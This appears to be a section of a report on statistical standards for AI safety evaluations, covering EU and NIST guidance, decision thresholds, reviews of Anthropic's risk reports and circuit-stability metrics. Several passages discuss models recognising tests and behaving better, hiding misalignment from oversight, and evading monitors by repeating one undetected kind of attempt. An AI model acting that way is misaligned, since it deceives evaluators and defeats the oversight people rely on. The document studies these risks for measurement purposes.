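No official document quoted here specifies how small the sampling error of a safety claim must be. The strongest wording is in the European Union's Code of Practice, which tells developers of general-purpose AI models how to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary tool. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk. In its opening principles, signatories recognise that they will often need "at least the state of the art", except where a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

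Appendix 3 of the chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Internal validity means that a result is correct for the conditions of the test, and external validity means that it carries over to real use. Sampling error affects internal validity, and it also affects external validity when the questions represent a wider population. But the three requirements leave the evaluator to choose the sample size, the confidence level and the source of error that an interval should cover.

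The same appendix is more specific about elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises section 3.2 as requiring methods that "minimize under-elicitation and model deception". The methods must also match the capabilities of people who might misuse the model. Such methods include giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training.

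In the United States, NIST has published two documents with different purposes. One, NIST AI 800-2, covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests. NIST announced it in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as an initial public draft of "preliminary best practices" for voluntary adoption, with comments open until 31 March. The international network still linked to that draft in July, so an evaluator who cites it should give the version.

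In NIST AI 800-3, the February report that distinguished benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues write that there is "no one-size-fits-all formula for quantifying AI performance" and ask evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. They demonstrate generalized linear mixed models, which treat each question's difficulty as a random draw from a distribution. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, the mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but they required more assumptions.

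That trade-off matters near a limit. If a simple interval ends at 5.3%, above the limit, and a mixed model's interval ends at 4.8%, below it, the release depends on whether question difficulty follows the assumed distribution. Readers need to see both intervals and the checks on that assumption. Mixed models also reveal problems with the questions. In the NIST data, question writers' difficulty labels for GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models, so stratifying by such labels might add little precision.

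The international network, whose members include the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, wrote its guidance for third-party evaluators. The network recommends using a power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough questions, balancing statistical power against budget, and checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. These rules are sensible, but the guidance mainly covers existing capability tests. It leaves out tests of how often a model misbehaves, most problems specific to agents, attempts to break safeguards, and the interpretation of results. Most of the claims in this section concern one of these omitted topics.

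Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard that resembles a checklist for published safety results, in August 2025. It first covered chemical and biological benchmarks, and it is meant to help outsiders judge whether a developer's report gives enough detail to assess a test's rigour. Its criteria include reporting a measure of uncertainty along with the scores. Like the pollsters' code, it requires only disclosure, so a developer could meet it with a wide interval and a weak conclusion.

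### One rule for every claim, or stricter rules for higher stakes

A fixed rule, such as a 95% interval for every result, lets outsiders check whether an evaluator followed it, makes results from different laboratories easier to compare, and prevents anyone from picking a convenient confidence level after seeing the data. But it requires the same confidence level whether the failure being measured is a mildly rude answer or help with a biological weapon.

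The case for stricter rules at higher stakes follows from a simple comparison of costs. Let *u* be the probability that a model's failure rate is above the limit. Releasing such a model costs *R*, and holding back a model that is actually below the limit costs *H*. Releasing has the lower expected cost when *uR* is less than (1 − *u*)*H*, or

*u* < *H*/(*H* + *R*)

If a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a wrong delay, the developer should release only when *u* is below 5%. If it is 999 times as bad, *u* has to be below 0.1%. With a uniform prior, the 12 failures in 400 independent trials give a *u* of about 3.5%, which meets the first standard but not the second. With a design effect of 2, *u* is about 12%, which meets neither.

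The next table applies these ratios to a test of 400 independent prompts with a 5% limit, using Clopper–Pearson confidence bounds. The confidence level is only approximately 1 − *u*, and a different prior would change how closely the two match.

| Wrong release costs this many times a wrong delay | Confidence level | Most failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 3% |
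|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 14 | 98% | 77% |
| 19 | 95% | 12 | 94% | 58% |
| 99 | 99% | 10 | 82% | 34% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 7 | 45% | 9% |

A stricter standard with the same 400 prompts mostly blocks good models, so higher stakes call for larger tests as well as a higher confidence level. Higher stakes usually also call for a lower limit. Under the zero-failure bound, a lower limit requires more prompts, so testing alone soon becomes impractical.

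The two costs are hard to estimate and the developer has an interest in the answer, which weakens the cost argument. A company that loses revenue with every week of delay may sincerely put the ratio at 19 when the people exposed to the risk would put it at 999. It seems reasonable to have one fixed rule for disclosure, so that any reader can recalculate the interval at another confidence level, and to require a higher confidence level for decisions with greater potential harm. Someone other than the team that wants the release should set that level before the test.

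### Whether error bars are the main problem

Some evaluators would say that this attention to sampling error is misplaced because other sources of error are larger. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or the evaluator may fail to elicit its full capabilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluations without effective elicitation "risk significantly misestimating what a model can do".

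In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, the tests meant to detect harmful goals or behaviour. METR (2026) saw a risk that the model's awareness of being evaluated had weakened the results. Running more trials of the same kind would not have resolved this concern.

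Suppose a model recognises 40% of the test prompts as tests and never fails on those, but fails on 5% of the rest. The measured failure rate will be about 3%, but the model will fail 5% of the time in real use. Running more trials will not remove this difference.

Misinterpreting a test result can mislead as much as a biased test. Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model's ability to find errors planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment. A narrow interval for the first ability therefore barely reduces uncertainty about the second.

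A similar problem affects METR's own time horizons, which express a model's ability as the time people need for the tasks it can do. In a METR (2026) note, one of the research's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Better error bars would help with the first mistake. The second includes reading a time horizon as how long a model can work on its own, which is a mistake about the estimand.

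These critics are right that sampling error is often the smaller problem, as it was in the election polls, but evaluators need adequate samples to find the larger problems. To see whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an evaluator might compare ordinary test prompts with versions rewritten to look like real use. If the failure rates are 3% and 5%, 400 prompts of each kind would reveal the difference only about 30% of the time. The evaluator could easily conclude that recognition made no difference, the same error as with the "not significantly worse" model. Experiments on whether better prompts or tools improve a model's score need adequate samples for the same reason.

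An evaluator who has already recorded the result for each prompt can also calculate error bars in minutes, while better elicitation may take weeks. Reporting error bars therefore takes little money away from elicitation, though it uses space in the report. The objection does apply to spending a testing budget on 10,000 more prompts from an unrealistic template when a few hundred realistic ones would be more informative.

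### A safety case that rests on likelihoods in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers catastrophic risks from misalignment, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is an argument built from numbered claims. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight Anthropic relies on. Claim 3 is that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Of its four supporting claims, two put such misalignment at "unlikely" and two at "somewhat unlikely".

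Four moderately strong arguments can together justify a much stronger conclusion, but only if they are fairly independent. Suppose each argument alone would reduce the probability of misalignment from 50% to 20%, which divides the odds by four. Four independent arguments would divide the odds by 256 and leave a probability of about 0.4%. If all four depended on the same assumption, the probability might stay near 20%. Related arguments add less evidence than independent ones, just as related prompts do in the design effect.

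Here the arguments do share an assumption. A lack of observed misalignment is reassuring only if Claim 1 is right that the models could not have hidden it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is wrong, and a 20% chance of severe misalignment if it is. The total probability is then at least 2%, however many clean test results there are. When the harm is a catastrophe, it matters a great deal whether 2% counts as "very unlikely", and readers can't check this from the words alone.

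Sampling does affect some of the claims. Anthropic supports its claim that harm is likely to be mitigated by arguing that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts and that monitoring would catch at least one. If a monitor catches 30% of attempts and the results are independent, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten. But suppose it catches 60% of attempts of one kind and none of another equally common kind, and a model sticks to one kind. The average is still 30%, but the chance of catching the model is only about 50%. An error bar for the average detection rate would not show this, so the detection rate for each kind of attempt matters more.

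METR reviewed two parts of the report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the document, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

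The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was based on far more information, including a private version of the report and extensive other data that Anthropic shared. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

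This disagreement shows why precision has to be judged against a particular decision. Both organisations' plausible ranges for catastrophic risk lead to the same conclusion, so a more precise estimate would not change it. But METR's range for the threshold includes values on both sides. If a threshold were a doubling in the speed of research, and the best estimate were 1.8 times with a range from 1.3 to 2.5, the estimate would be below the threshold, but the range would not rule out that the model had crossed it. Plausibility may well be the right standard for an early warning, because waiting for conclusive evidence would delay it.

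Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside organisations can yet audit such judgements. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and that companies don't usually make claims that others could have "cleanly verified or falsified". Anthropic's numbered claims are an improvement because they let a critic say which step is weak, but "somewhat unlikely" is still hard to prove wrong. METR has partly made up for this by asking questions. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February edition of the report, drew on answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version.

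Putting a number on every claim would not necessarily help, because a made-up 3% is no better than "very unlikely". In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared two leading approaches to quantitative risk modelling and held a workshop with 22 experts. They produced an agenda of open questions, so a strict numerical standard for whole safety cases would be premature. A developer can still give a rough range for each expert judgement, state which claims share an assumption, and report statistical intervals for the parts based on samples.

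### Whether 0.8 is a good bar for circuits

Méloux and colleagues propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8, which is the closest thing interpretability has to a numerical standard. The threshold is a useful warning sign, because a circuit that changes a lot when the prompts are redrawn should not be presented as the mechanism behind a behaviour. But it has several faults as a general pass mark.

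A Jaccard index threshold of 0.80 is stricter for small circuits than for large ones. Replacing one connection in a circuit of *k* connections gives an index of (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1), which is below 0.80 for any circuit with fewer than nine connections. A circuit of 100 connections can have 11 replaced and still reach 0.80. Very large circuits can reach the threshold by chance. Two random circuits that each contain a share *f* of a model's connections have an expected index of about *f*/(2 − *f*), or 0.82 when *f* is 90%. Researchers should therefore compare the index with the value for random circuits of the same size.

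An average can also hide a split between two different circuits. If half of the redrawn datasets give one circuit and half give another, and the index between the two is 0.6, the mean over all pairs is about 0.8. The index also weights every connection equally, so swapping a trivial connection counts as much as swapping a vital one.

As with failure rates, the precision has to suit the use. A claim that a certain attention head matters should report how often that head appears in the redrawn circuits. A head that appears in 80 of 100 has a frequency of 80%, with a Monte Carlo standard error of 4 points. If engineers want to disable a circuit to stop a harmful behaviour, they should disable each of the redrawn circuits and measure the failure rate on new prompts. Two circuits with little overlap might work equally well, in which case a low index would not matter. A mean index of 0.85 would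 not be enough if one redrawn circuit in ten left the behaviour intact.

### Minimum disclosures for three kinds of claim

None of the standards above sets minimum disclosures according to how people will use a result. The table is a proposal inferred from the evidence and calculations so far, and no official body has adopted it. An exploratory claim suggests something to investigate, a comparative claim ranks models or methods, and a safety-critical claim supports a decision such as releasing a model. Each column adds to the requirements in the columns to its left.

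| | Exploratory | Comparative | Safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Model version, settings and kinds of prompt | Whether the claim covers a fixed list or a wider population | The real use that the claim covers, and known gaps in the prompts |
| Sample | Numbers of prompts, groups and runs | Whether both sides had the same prompts | A sample size justified by a power calculation |
| Error | The spread across prompts or redrawn datasets, and what it leaves out | An interval for the difference, allowing for related prompts | A one-sided limit suited to rare failures, including error from the judge |
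| Choices | How many versions, tests or features the researchers tried | The main comparison, named in advance | Limit, margin, confidence level and stopping rule, fixed in advance |
| Other threats | Any obvious bias | How the result changes with another judge or prompt source | Evidence on elicitation and test recognition, with its own error bars |
| Decision | None | The smallest difference that would matter | What the developer would do at each end of the range |

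The requirements in the exploratory column are light because researchers should be able to publish an odd circuit found with 50 prompts, provided they report the number of prompts and say that the circuit was the most interesting of the 30 they examined. Most of the requirements in the comparative column are also easy to meet, since they need only the result for each prompt and a record of which prompts belong together.

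Meeting the standards in the safety-critical column takes a lot of testing, and for very rare harms testing alone cannot meet them. The developer should then state the upper limit that the tests support and how much of the remaining confidence comes from judgement. For example, if a developer claims that a model fails less than once in a million trials, and the model has passed 3,000 independent trials without a failure, the tests support a limit of one in 1,000. Support for the other factor of 1,000 has to come from safeguards, knowledge of how the model works or experience with similar models, and the developer should say which.
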